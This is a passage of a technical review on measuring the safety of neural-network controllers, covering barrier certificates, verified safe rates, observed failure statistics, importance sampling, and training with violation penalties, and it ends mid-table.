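The probabilities in the model come from the faults. The system's exact position within a box is unknown, so the model checker always uses the worst case, and its result is an upper limit for every state in the box. For example, if the pole could fall only when the fault occurred at two particular steps, the limit would be 0.2², or 4 per cent.

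These limits provide more information than a single share because, for each threshold, Bacci and Parker can add up the volume of starting states whose failure probability is provably below it. At a threshold just above zero, this is the volume of states from which even the faults cannot cause a failure within the horizon. For CartPole, they found large regions with limits close to 0.

The analysis covers only 7 time steps, while the training episodes lasted up to 1,000. For the pendulum, the model already had about 160,000 states after 7 steps, and about 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting the least certain boxes. The computation took roughly 50 minutes.

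A limit p on the probability of failure over 7 steps does not by itself give a limit over 1,000, because the system may be in a much worse state after the seventh step. But if the analysis also proves that every trajectory without a failure ends the 7 steps in a region where the same limit applies, the risks of 143 consecutive periods can be added. The failure probability over 1,000 steps is then at most 143p, or 14.3 per cent when p = 0.1 per cent. This holds even if the periods are not independent.

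### Barrier and Lyapunov certificates

A barrier certificate can prove safety for an unlimited time without following trajectories. It is a function B that assigns a number to every state. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, by Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses three conditions, where f(x, π(x)) is the state that follows x under the policy π and λ is a constant between 0 and 1:

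- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) for every state that is not unsafe.

An episode starts with B at or below 0. By the third condition, B stays at or below 0 after the next step, and therefore after every later step. B is positive in every unsafe state, so the system never enters one.

The object that halves its distance from 0 has the certificate B(x) = |x| − 2, with λ = 1/2. The third condition requires |x|/2 − 2 ≤ |x|/2 − 1, which is always true. This single check covers all future steps, whereas the propagated intervals failed after two. A verifier has to reason about only one step, so over-approximation does not compound, but it must check that step for every state in a large region.

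Every state with B(x) ≤ 0 is a safe starting state, so the set of these states has a certified starting-state volume. A program can measure this volume with boxes, as it does for the safe rate. The volume depends on the certificate as well as the policy, since another function might certify a larger region for the same policy. Failing to find a certificate does not show that the policy is unsafe.

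A Lyapunov function proves that the system also settles at a target state. It is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step:

V(f(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x in the region other than the target.

If this condition holds wherever V(x) ≤ c, no trajectory that starts in that region can leave it. If the region also contains no unsafe state, every such trajectory is safe. For simple functions V, the region's volume has a formula. For example, with V(x) = x₁² + 4x₂² and c = 1, the region is an ellipse of area π/2, which is 39 per cent of a square state space where each coordinate runs from −1 to 1.

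For complicated systems, engineers often train a network to serve as the certificate, and a verifier then has to check that network because the guarantee may not hold otherwise. Nath and colleagues tested a filter that used a learned barrier function to correct a robot's actions, and only 46.4 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs stayed safe. They attribute this to training that enforces the conditions only at sampled states.

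### Testing a learned safe set

Control barrier functions describe what a machine can do under suitable control, rather than what one fixed policy does. Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *VertexCBF*, trained networks to recognise the maximal safe set of 15 simulated systems. Safe states here have values of 0 or more, the opposite of the convention above. To label training examples, they searched over sequences of extreme control inputs, such as full braking. This works when a system's equations are known and the control input enters them linearly, because some extreme input is then almost always among the best.

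Derajić and colleagues have no proof that the networks are right, so they tested them in simulation. They drew starting states at random and, at each step, applied the action that increased the network's safety value most. They report three measures:

- The false-safe rate is the share of states predicted safe from which the simulated run violates the constraint.
- The false-unsafe rate is the share of states predicted unsafe from which the run stays safe.
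- The effective safe volume is the share of the state space predicted safe, multiplied by 1 minus the false-safe rate.

The table gives averages over five training runs. The last column is derived from the other three and compares the effective safe volume with the total volume from which the simulated runs stayed safe, including states the network wrongly predicted to be unsafe.

| System | State variables | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Effective safe volume | Share of safe volume recognised |
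|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.00% | 1.11% | 0.22 | 96% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 0.16% | 2.64% | 0.32 | 95% |
| Landing rocket | 7 | 1.17% | 5.95% | 0.24 | 84% |
| Quadruped trunk | 9 | 0.07% | 3.14% | 0.07 | about 70% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 1.07% | 10.10% | 0.91 | 99% |

A small effective volume may reflect the system's physics more than the network's quality. For example, the pendulum's network recognises nearly all the safe states, but those states fill less than a quarter of the state space.

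The false-unsafe rate is also easy to misread, because it is a fraction of the states outside the predicted safe set, not of the whole state space. The quadruped's rate is only 3.14 per cent, but 93 per cent of its state space is outside the predicted set, so the missed safe states fill about 2.9 per cent of the space. That is a lot compared with the 7 per cent that the predicted set covers. The quadrotor's rate is three times as high but hardly matters, because only 8 per cent of its state space is outside the predicted set.

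For systems with up to four state variables, Derajić and colleagues could compare the predictions with a safe set computed on a grid. They divided the volume where the two sets overlap by the total volume they cover. The result was 96.4 per cent for the pendulum and 93.4 per cent for the cart-pole, close to the shares in the table.

The false-safe rate depends on how far ahead the training search extends. In tests with an underwater vehicle, a 4-second search led to a false-safe rate of 1.15 per cent. When Derajić and colleagues shortened the search to 0.8 seconds, less than the vehicle needs to brake, the rate rose to 3.94 per cent. The shorter search had labelled states safe when a collision was already unavoidable, the same mistake as in the late-braking cart's property.

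All these volumes are estimated from samples, and the simulated runs last for a limited time. Derajić and colleagues also used one of the networks on a real robot, which avoided pedestrians in all ten trials. With so few trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 26 per cent.

### When the environment changes

A new obstacle can invalidate a barrier certificate even if the policy has not changed, because the certificate may be at or below 0 in states that are now unsafe. Lv and colleagues draw a box around the obstacle, keep the old certificate outside the box, and compute a new one inside. They also check every possible crossing of the box's edge, so that a trajectory cannot become unsafe by passing from one certificate to the other.

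The repair first keeps the policy fixed and adjusts only the last layer of the certificate's network, which is a linear optimisation problem. If that fails, it also adjusts the policy inside the box. As a last resort, it retrains both the policy and the certificate there.

The method proves the conditions for all states by checking them on a grid with a safety margin. For example, suppose a quantity must stay at or below 0 and changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. If every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, it is enough for the quantity to be at most −0.05 at every grid point. The proof assumes a known, deterministic environment and known limits on how fast the policy, the certificate and the environment's response can change.

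Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four control tasks, and the repair succeeded every time. Retraining everything from scratch succeeded only for the first obstacle in three of the tasks; in all other cases it exceeded its two-hour limit. In the three cases where both methods worked, the repair was 17.3 times faster on average, with a range of 3.5 to 26. After all five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2 per cent lower than the original policy's.

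On two of the tasks, a box with margins 0.6 times the usual width left too little room for a valid certificate, while a box with margins 1.4 times the usual width required retraining inside it. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a box twice the size of the obstacle.

The experiments report whether each repair succeeded and how long it took, but they don't report the volume of the certified region. An engineer who publishes a certified share would have to measure it again after every new obstacle. The safe rates of single-decision properties remain valid if the repair changed only the certificate. If it also changed the policy, a verifier needs to recheck only the parts of each precondition that overlap the repaired box.

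## Comparison with observed failure rates

If the safe rate measures safety, policies with a low safe rate should fail more often in operation or simulation. The most direct evidence comes from Corsi and colleagues' 2021 aircraft experiment. They measured how often six networks with equal reward broke the two rules about turning towards an intruder, and estimated how often each network would cause a collision.

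### Six aircraft policies

The last column divides the violation rate by the collision rate.

| Model | Violation rate | Estimated collision rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| acas_50 | about 50% | 14.21% | 3.5 |
| acas_40 | about 40% | 9.34% | 4.3 |
| acas_30 | about 30% | 8.22% | 3.6 |
| acas_20 | about 20% | 5.04% | 4.0 |
| acas_10 | about 10% | 3.71% | 2.7 |
| acas_05 | about 5% | 0.72% | 6.9 |
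| acas_og, which obeys the 15 standard properties | not given | 0.56% | – |

The six models rank in the same order by violation rate and by collision rate. If the rates were unrelated, the chance of this would be 1 in 720. The relation is also close to linear, with a correlation of 0.98, and the collision rate is about 0.27 times the violation rate.

But the line is least useful for the safest models, which are the ones an engineer might deploy. It predicts collision rates of 1.3 per cent for the best model and 2.6 per cent for the second best, while the estimated rates are 0.72 and 3.71 per cent. The second-best model has twice the violation rate of the best one and five times its collision rate.

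Corsi and colleagues also made the models easy to order by choosing ones with violation rates about 10 points apart. An engineer who has trained many networks is more likely to choose among several with rates near 5 per cent. The ratios in the table run from 2.7 to 6.9. If other models vary as much, the engineer can be sure which of two models collides more often only when one's violation rate is more than 2.6 times the other's.

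The collision rates don't come from flights, not even simulated ones. Corsi and colleagues took a dataset of dangerous situations with a correct action for each, and compared the networks' actions with the correct ones. This makes the test weaker than it looks, for several reasons:

- Both rates judge one decision at a time. A wrong advisory that the network would correct a second later may count as a collision, and the estimate cannot show how several poor decisions add up.
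- The two rates probably overlap. In many of the dataset's situations the correct action must be to turn away from a close intruder, which is nearly what the two rules require. Some of the correlation is then built in.
- The dataset consists of dangerous situations, so 0.72 per cent is not a collision rate per flight.

The model that obeys all 15 standard properties still had a collision rate of 0.56 per cent, so Corsi and colleagues conclude that these properties do not guarantee collision avoidance. They also point out that their best model came close, at 0.72 per cent, although its two rules need little knowledge of the environment. This comparison covers only two models, and the table gives no sample size. With separate random samples, it would take about 19,000 situations per model to distinguish the two rates with 95 per cent confidence.

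The ratio between the violation rate and the collision rate also changes with the task, so no single factor converts one into the other. In the 2024 tests of adversarial inputs, the navigation robot's violation rate and ordinary collision rate were both about 1 to 3 per cent, while every aircraft model's violation rate was several times its collision rate. One reason is that the robot's collision rate counts whole episodes and the aircraft estimate counts single decisions.

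In 2020, Corsi and colleagues compared proved safe rates on three ACAS Xu properties with a count of property failures in simulation, which they considered an imprecise measure of the safe rate. That count could still be a good estimate of how often the networks violate the properties in the encounters the simulator produces.

### Scores during training

The same 2020 paper plots the safe rate over whole training runs, next to the reward or the share of successful episodes. The tasks were CartPole, robot navigation and the mechanical arm, each run five times with different random seeds. In 2021 Corsi and colleagues published similar curves for the two robot tasks.

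The safe rate starts high, before the agents can do anything useful. Corsi and colleagues explain that untrained agents tend to stay still or move around near their starting position. A robot that hardly moves seldom collides, so the high score isn't exactly wrong, but it doesn't indicate how the robot would behave while working.

The rules themselves contribute to this effect. Consider a policy that ignores its inputs and always takes the same action. Its mean safe rate follows directly from the wording of the rules:

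| Task | Rules | Safe rate of a fixed action |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Push towards the side where the pole leans (one rule per side) | 50% |
| Navigation, 2020 | With obstacles close on one side and in front, turn to the other side (one rule per side) | 0% for driving straight, 50% for turning |
| Navigation, 2021 | Never turn towards a close obstacle (one rule per side); go straight if the target is ahead and no obstacle is in range | 100% for driving straight, 33% for turning |
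| Mechanical arm | Never rotate a joint beyond its limit (12 rules, 12 actions) | 92% |

A robot that always drives straight ahead has a perfect safe rate on the 2021 navigation rules, and it hits the first wall in its path. For the arm, each rule forbids one of the twelve actions, so a fixed action breaks exactly one rule. Choosing at random gives the same 92 per cent on average. An arm that scores 92 per cent has therefore shown no more caution than chance. (Fixed actions do not explain all the curves, since Corsi and colleagues report high early values for CartPole too.)

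After this first stage, the safe rate follows the success rate. In CartPole, this continues until the end of training. In the robot tasks, the safe rate falls late in training while the success rate remains high, which Corsi and colleagues attribute to shorter and riskier paths. The safe rate also becomes unstable, and snapshots with the same success rate have very different safe rates.

Neither paper plots collisions, but an episode that ends in a collision does not count as a success. Collisions must therefore be rare when the success rate is high, so the late fall in the safe rate cannot have come with many more collisions in the simulated rooms. Corsi and colleagues see the fall as a danger that the success rate does not reveal. The violations may instead lie in inputs that the trained policy rarely receives. The curves are not enough to decide between these explanations, partly because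 each success rate covers only the last 100 episodes. A policy that fails 3 per cent of the time could still succeed in all 100.

### What a count of failures can establish

That figure comes from the same calculation as for random draws that find no violation, with independent episodes in place of draws. Setting the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate p that is still plausible after n episodes without a failure:

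p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no side effects are observed. The approximation is called the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30. With ten episodes, the rule gives a limit of 30 per cent, while the exact limit is 26 per cent.

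If failures do occur, the limit rises:

| Failures in n episodes | Upper limit, 95% confidence | Episodes to show a rate below 1% | Episodes to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 3 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 6.3 million |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050 | 10.5 million |

If each episode lasts a minute, one robot running continuously would take 5.7 years to complete 3 million episodes. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time would take about two days.

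Each of the 25 Jumping World networks from the 2024 study completed 500 episodes without a collision. That is enough to put each network's collision rate below 0.6 per cent, but not to support a tighter limit.

Failure rates estimated from small counts are imprecise even when the counts are not zero. In the previous section, the motion planner had seven collisions in a million simulated runs. The 95 per cent interval for the true rate is 2.8 to 14.4 per million, so the upper end is about five times the lower.

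These limits assume that the policy does not change during the test and that the test episodes resemble those in later use. They also depend on what the testers record. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that reported no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them and how long they followed the patients. Readers of a robot test can likewise ask whether the log includes light contacts and near misses, and how long an episode lasts.

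A log can also be too coarse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can intervene unnecessarily or fail to intervene when it should, and these mistakes have very different consequences. If the log counts failures without recording their kind, an assessor may try to compensate by interpreting the data cautiously, but the paper shows that this can still lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

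Interventions also make failure rates harder to measure. If the monitor brakes and no failure follows, the braking may not have been necessary. Someone has to estimate what would have happened without it, usually by simulation, so the result depends on the simulator. The same problem arises when a human supervisor can stop a robot during testing.

### The cost of demonstrating very low rates

Aviation and other life-critical uses require failure rates far below one in a million. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. The mean time to failure of such a system is about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years to occur, on average. A test with no failures would have to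 run three times as long to show with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the requirement.

Their calculation also converts the requirement into a failure rate per input. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour mission. To fail in only one mission in a billion, it can fail on at most 2.8 in 10¹⁵ inputs.

Testing faster than real time reduces the wait. The expected test time until the first failure is

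D = R × K × t / P,

where R is the time needed to test one input, K the number of inputs per hour, t the length of a mission and P the permitted probability of failure per mission. Butler and Finelli saw little hope in this for flight control. Real-time programs usually need most of the available time for each input, and a tester must also work out whether each answer was correct.

Neither obstacle applies to a small neural network with a written safety property. An ACAS Xu network takes half a second per million runs, so it processes inputs 200,000 times faster than they arrive in flight control, and checking the postcondition adds almost no time. The formula then gives 5.7 years on one computer, or about two days on a thousand.

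But this only tests the network's decisions one at a time. The inputs must also follow the operational distribution, and nobody knows a real distribution well enough to make the result reliable at a few parts in 10¹⁵. Testing the closed loop also requires simulating the aircraft and its surroundings, which takes longer than running the network. The main difficulty is therefore now making the tests realistic, rather than running enough of them.

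Butler and Finelli also rejected extrapolating a program's reliability from its record of bug fixes. In one experiment, successive fixes reduced a program's failure probability per input from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of these bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing in real time. Retraining a network after each failure has the same drawback, because the remaining failures become harder to find.

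Running several separately written programs and letting them vote does not help either. The calculated reliability is high only if the programs fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. The 2024 study found that networks trained from different starting weights tend to have violations in different places, but that is far from showing that they fail independently.

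Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise concluded that only fairly modest reliability claims for software have a scientific basis. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

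### Miles driven by autonomous cars

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, made the same argument for autonomous cars. In 2013, American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a car completes each mile without a fatality with probability R, the number of fatality-free miles needed for confidence C is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

This is the exact form of the rule of three. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20 per cent requires observing about 96 deaths, which at the human rate would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

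More frequent events take far fewer miles to study. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car does no worse. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, reports 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark. The difference is 841 crashes, which implies about 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,026. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the reported reduction is 95 per cent, or 55 crashes, which implies that about three occurred. With three events, the reduction could be anywhere between about 85 and 99 per cent, even if the benchmark is exact.

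*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that Kalra and Paddock's model, like similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo, uses the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This objection does not affect their figure of 275 million miles, which comes from the binomial distribution. It also matters little for their figure of 8.8 billion miles, because 96 deaths are enough for the normal approximation to work well.

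A more fundamental reply is that nobody puts a car on the road without some reason to think it safe. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, include this earlier confidence in the calculation. Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before any road test, that the fatality rate is no higher than an ambitious goal ε, and let p be the rate that the test should rule out exceeding. Many probability distributions fit this belief. Zhao and colleagues use the one that leads to the lowest confidence after the test, so that the calculation does not add unjustified optimism. Without fatalities, 95 per cent confidence then takes about

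n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

miles. (The 19 comes from the odds of 95 to 5.) If p is the human rate and ε is a hundred times lower, a prior confidence of 90 per cent reduces the requirement from 275 million miles to 69 million. A prior confidence of 10 per cent raises it to 476 million. The break-even point is at about 49 per cent, and an assessor who starts with 95 per cent confidence needs no miles at all. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, an author of one reply to Kalra acknowledges that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the earlier confidence.

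A single death greatly increases the mileage this method requires. With 90 per cent prior confidence, supporting a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles takes about 190 million miles if there are no deaths and 3.9 billion if there is one. Under the distribution that leads to the lowest confidence, a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the car does not meet it.

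Changing the software also requires more driving. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality and the company replaces it with version B. An assessor who is 99 per cent confident that B is no worse needs about 19 million more miles, and one who is 80 per cent confident needs 170 million. For a policy that engineers retrain often, this is a serious disadvantage of counting failures compared with computing a new safe rate, which takes only another run of the verifier.

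Verification can contribute to the prior confidence, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but a safe rate of 96 per cent is not a 96 per cent confidence that the failure rate meets a goal. Zhao and colleagues would base θ on how many of the earlier systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe in long use. For learned controllers, that would take a large collection of policies with both a verified score and a measured failure rate, and six aircraft models with estimated collision rates are only a very small start.

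### Making rare failures frequent

Rare-event simulation reduces the number of runs by making failures common and then correcting for this. In importance sampling, the engineer draws the conditions of each run from a distribution q that produces many failures, instead of the true distribution p. The estimated failure rate is

(w₁ + … + wₙ) / n,

where wᵢ is p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) if run i fails and 0 if it does not. A failure that q makes a thousand times more likely therefore counts for a thousandth.

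Suppose a drone hits a wall only when a gust from the left exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, and the gusts are normally distributed. This happens on about one flight in a million. Estimating the rate with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 98 million ordinary simulated flights. If an engineer draws the gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, half of the flights end in a collision, and about 540 flights are enough for the same standard error.

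If the drone also fails in equally strong gusts from the right, the true failure rate is two in a million. The estimate stays at one in a million because the shifted distribution almost never produces such gusts. The standard error also stays small, so it doesn't reveal the missed failures.

Engineers seldom know in advance which conditions cause failures. The cross-entropy method searches for them iteratively. Each round simulates a batch of runs, keeps those that came closest to failure, and fits a new distribution to their conditions for the next round. The method can still concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another. Salako and Muhammad mention applications of both techniques to autonomous vehicles, and note that such methods typically need detailed data or validated simulation models.

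A verifier could help with the search because its violating and undecided boxes include every input in the precondition where the network might break the rule. An engineer who starts runs from all of these boxes will not overlook a second group of violations. The 2024 experiments similarly started agents near violating inputs, but without the correction. If one ordinary Jumping World episode in a thousand came that close to the violating inputs, the collision rates of 1 to 2 per cent measured there would add one or two collisions per 100,000 episodes to the overall rate.

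### The two measures side by side

| | Safe rate | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Share of a precondition on which a verifier has proved a rule | Share of episodes, hours or miles with an unwanted event |
| Distribution | Uniform over the precondition, including inputs that never occur | Whatever the test episodes contained |
| Time span | One decision | A whole episode, including the response of the environment |
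| Requirements | The network and a written rule | A machine or simulator, and a definition of failure |
| Best possible result | No violation anywhere in the precondition | A rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence |
| Blind spots | Situations without a rule, the frequency of violations, the effect of several decisions together | Failures too rare for n episodes, conditions absent from the tests |
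| After retraining | Run the verifier again | Start a new count, or justify using the old one |

When the two measures disagree, the direction of the disagreement helps locate the cause. A high safe rate with many failures suggests that the rules do not cover the real danger, as with the robot that always drives straight and the cart that brakes late.

A low safe rate with few observed failures has at least two possible causes. The broken rule may have little to do with accidents, as with the second ACAS Xu property, or the tests may not have reached the violating inputs. An engineer can distinguish the two by starting episodes at those inputs. If hardly any episodes end in a collision, the rule is probably too strict. If many do, the engineer has to find out how often ordinary operation reaches those inputs, and the clean test record gives only an upper limit on that frequency.

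## Choosing, training and guarding policies with the score

Engineers can use the safe rate to choose the policy with the best score or to train a policy to score better. They can also use the unsafe regions identified in computing the score to block bad actions while the robot is running. Each use also tests whether the safe rate tracks safety, because if it does, engineers who act on it should see fewer failures.

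### Choosing from a pool of policies

The largest selection experiment used yes/no verdicts instead of fractions. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) used three common algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, to train policies for a small wheeled robot, and kept 260 policies from each. Each policy is a network with two layers of 16 units. It takes seven laser distances and the target's angle and distance as inputs, and chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. All 780 policies had a success rate of at least 96 per cent in training, so there was no obvious reason to prefer one over another.

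They then checked every policy against six properties. Three collision properties forbid the robot from moving forward when an obstacle straight ahead, slightly to the left, or slightly to the right is so close that one step would hit it. These properties apply only where the robot has room to turn, so they never require an impossible move in a dead end.

The other three forbid endless turning on the spot, either alternating left and right or going in full circles in one direction. Proving these requires connecting up to twelve consecutive decisions without a map of the room. Amir and colleagues made this possible by setting the robot's turn to 30 degrees, the angle between neighbouring laser beams. After a turn, each reading moves to the next beam and only one is new.

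The table shows how many of the 260 policies per algorithm broke the rules.

| Training algorithm | At least one collision rule | Obstacle straight ahead | Endless left-right turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 248 | 260 |
| Reinforce | 256 | 254 | 145 |
| PPO | 236 | 197 | 214 |

Only 28 policies passed all three collision checks, and two, both trained with PPO, passed all six checks. The verifier ran out of time on 9.6 per cent of the checks, all of which concerned full circles.

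When Amir and colleagues ran flagged policies on a physical robot, it collided or kept turning as predicted. The verifier also found more violations than a gradient-based attack, which searches for bad inputs by following the slope of the network's outputs. Across the 2,340 collision checks, the verifier found 2,126 violations and the attack found 1,421.

The experiment shows that verification can find faults that success rates do not reveal. It does not show how much selection reduces collisions, because it did not compare how often the chosen and rejected policies collide in ordinary episodes. The difference could hardly have been large in the training episodes, since every policy succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time.

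Yes/no verdicts were enough here because the pool was so large. If two in 780 policies pass, a pool of 20 contains a passing policy only about 5 per cent of the time, so an engineer with 20 policies would need the violation rate to rank them. Sampling could estimate that rate even for the whole pool. With about 26,600 runs per policy, all 780 estimates for one property would be within 1.5 percentage points of the true rates, with 99 per cent confidence.

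Rules that only forbid actions also favour timid policies. Amir and colleagues therefore added a "bravery score", based on the shortest distance to an obstacle ahead at which a policy will still move forward. They found this distance by repeatedly halving the range from 0.18 to 1 metre, using the verifier to check whether a forward move was possible. Of the two policies that passed all six checks, one needed twice as much space as the other to move forward, so it might fail to reach a target close to a wall.

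A policy that satisfies a property can also violate it after further training. Each random seed produced five snapshots of one training run. Amir and colleagues counted the cases where a snapshot satisfied a full-circle rule and a later one violated it. They found 21 such cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO. An engineer should therefore verify the exact snapshot that will control the robot.

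### A violation penalty during training

Selection cannot produce a policy better than the best one in the pool. To improve the policies themselves, engineers often subtract a penalty from the reward after each collision, but the robot then has to collide many times before it learns which situations are dangerous. Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, used the violation rate as the penalty instead. At each step, their program does the following:

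1. Find the properties whose preconditions contain the current input.
2. Draw m random inputs from each of these preconditions.
3. Run the network on them and count how often it prefers the forbidden action.
4. Divide this count by the total number of inputs drawn.
5. Subtract the result from the reward.

For example, suppose two properties apply and the program draws 10,000 inputs for each. If the network prefers the forbidden action on 3,000 of the first set and 1,000 of the second, the penalty is 4,000/20,000, or 0.2. Reaching the target earns a reward of 1. When the robot collides, the program also creates a property that forbids the same action in a small box around that situation.

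A formal verifier would be too slow for this. On three navigation properties, ProVe took about 2 minutes 37 seconds on average, while sampling 10,000 inputs took 0.06 seconds. The mean violation rates were 76.53 and 76.17 per cent respectively. Sampling error would explain only about 0.1 point of the 0.36-point difference, so some of it probably comes from ProVe's grid or its treatment of undecided boxes.

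Marchesini and colleagues trained simulated robots in 4-by-4-metre rooms with fixed or moving obstacles. In the main experiments, the robots could drive straight through obstacles, and each contact counted as a collision. The direct path often earned more reward, which encouraged reckless driving. The table shows how the best policies from ten training runs per method performed in a larger room not used in training. Lagrangian PPO adjusts its collision penalty during training to keep collisions below a set limit. The last column is calculated from the other two.

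| Training method | Targets reached | Collisions | Collisions per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without a penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 |
| PPO with a collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| PPO with the violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 |

This is the most direct evidence that acting on the violation rate can reduce failures. The violation penalty led to 30 per cent fewer collisions than the collision penalty, a difference of almost three standard errors. The robots also reached more targets. Lagrangian PPO had about as few collisions as the violation penalty but reached only a third as many targets.

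The violation rates improved less clearly. Marchesini and colleagues verified the trained networks with ProVe and found that the summed rates were lower than with the collision penalty, by 8 per cent in the room with fixed obstacles and by 30 per cent with moving ones. For most individual properties, the difference was within the spread between training runs.

The way PPO learns may explain why collisions fell anyway. PPO makes actions more likely if they lead to more reward than expected. But the violation penalty depends on what the network would do throughout the precondition, rather than on the action it just took, so PPO's usual update discourages the actions that brought the robot into the precondition. The robot may learn to keep its distance from obstacles more than it learns to make better decisions near them.

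The method can work without handwritten rules. For a simulated drone, whose safety rules are hard to write, Marchesini and colleagues used only the properties created after unsafe events. The violation penalty still gave a better trade-off between reward and safety than a collision penalty or Lagrangian PPO.

A later journal article, *Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025), adds probabilistic guarantees for the sampled violation value. It reports fewer unsafe states and better performance than existing methods on standard benchmarks and real-robot navigation. The guarantees cover the accuracy of the penalty, but not the safety of the trained policy.

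### Rules left out of training

A penalty can improve the properties it covers and leave others unchanged or make them worse. Pore and colleagues tested this with their simulated surgical robot, which lifts fat tissue to expose a tumour. They subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the arm left a safe workspace or touched an organ, and used the violation rate only to measure the effect after training.

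Their eleven properties limit the arm's position in different directions. Five apply when it approaches the tumour and six when it lifts the tissue. The penalty reduced the mean violation rate from 27.02 to 3.07 per cent, with almost no effect on how much of the tumour the robot exposed. But the trained policy still had a violation rate of 24.4 per cent on the limit that protects the spinal column. Pore and colleagues point out that some properties matter more than others and suggest weighting them.

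They also trained three policies with penalties for only some of the limits. The table compares each with a policy trained without any penalty. The averages are calculated from the published rates for each property.

| Limits used in training | Mean violation rate on these limits | Mean on the other limits | Mean on the same other limits without a penalty | Worst rate on another limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
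| Three for approaching | 0% | 20.0% | 24.8% | 100% |
| Two for approaching, one for lifting | 4.8% | 25.2% | 23.2% | 100% |
| Five for lifting | 0.3% | 27.7% | 35.2% | 86.7% |

The policies did well on the limits they were trained on, but on the others they were on average about as unsafe as the policy without a penalty. Violation rates for some limits rose sharply, in one case from 11.3 per cent without a penalty to 100 per cent after training on three other limits.

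Pore and colleagues suggest that the policies may compensate for obeying some limits by breaking others, but they say this needs further investigation. The averages only weakly support this idea, since the mean rate on the omitted limits rose in just one of the three cases. Separate training runs can also differ considerably, and the table does not include the spread across runs. The safer conclusion is that a good score on the trained properties is weak evidence about the rest.

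### When the score becomes the target

A robot that never moves satisfies every "never do X" rule, as long as no rule forbids standing still. Untrained agents can get high safe rates by accident this way, and a violation penalty can train agents to stand still. Suppose a route earns a total reward of 3 and the robot spends 40 steps of it in states where a rule's precondition holds. If the network violates the rules on 10 per cent of the inputs there, the penalties of 0.1 per step add up to 4, and the robot does better by waiting in open space.

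Marchesini and colleagues did not observe such a collapse, though the violation penalty lowered the number of targets their robots reached from 10.0 without any penalty to 7.7. Robots trained with Lagrangian PPO reached few targets, which shows how much caution can reduce productivity, although that method limited collisions without using the score.

A policy can also improve its score by changing its decisions only inside the preconditions. It may still make the same mistakes just outside them or, like the late-braking cart, obey a rule that applies too late. The clearest warning comes from the CROP experiments, in which Marzari and colleagues compared four ways of training a navigation robot. One method used the violation rate on handwritten rules as a penalty, CROP used properties collected from the robot's own collisions, and the other two used only collisions. A formal verifier then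 measured how often each policy broke five handwritten rules.

The table gives the summed violation rates in the two training environments, scaled so that the collision penalty is 100. It also gives the results in an arena that was new to the robots.

| Training signal | Violations, fixed obstacles | Violations, moving obstacles | Collisions in the new arena | Targets in the new arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
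| Collected properties (CROP) | 67 | 76 | 1.8 | 8.8 |
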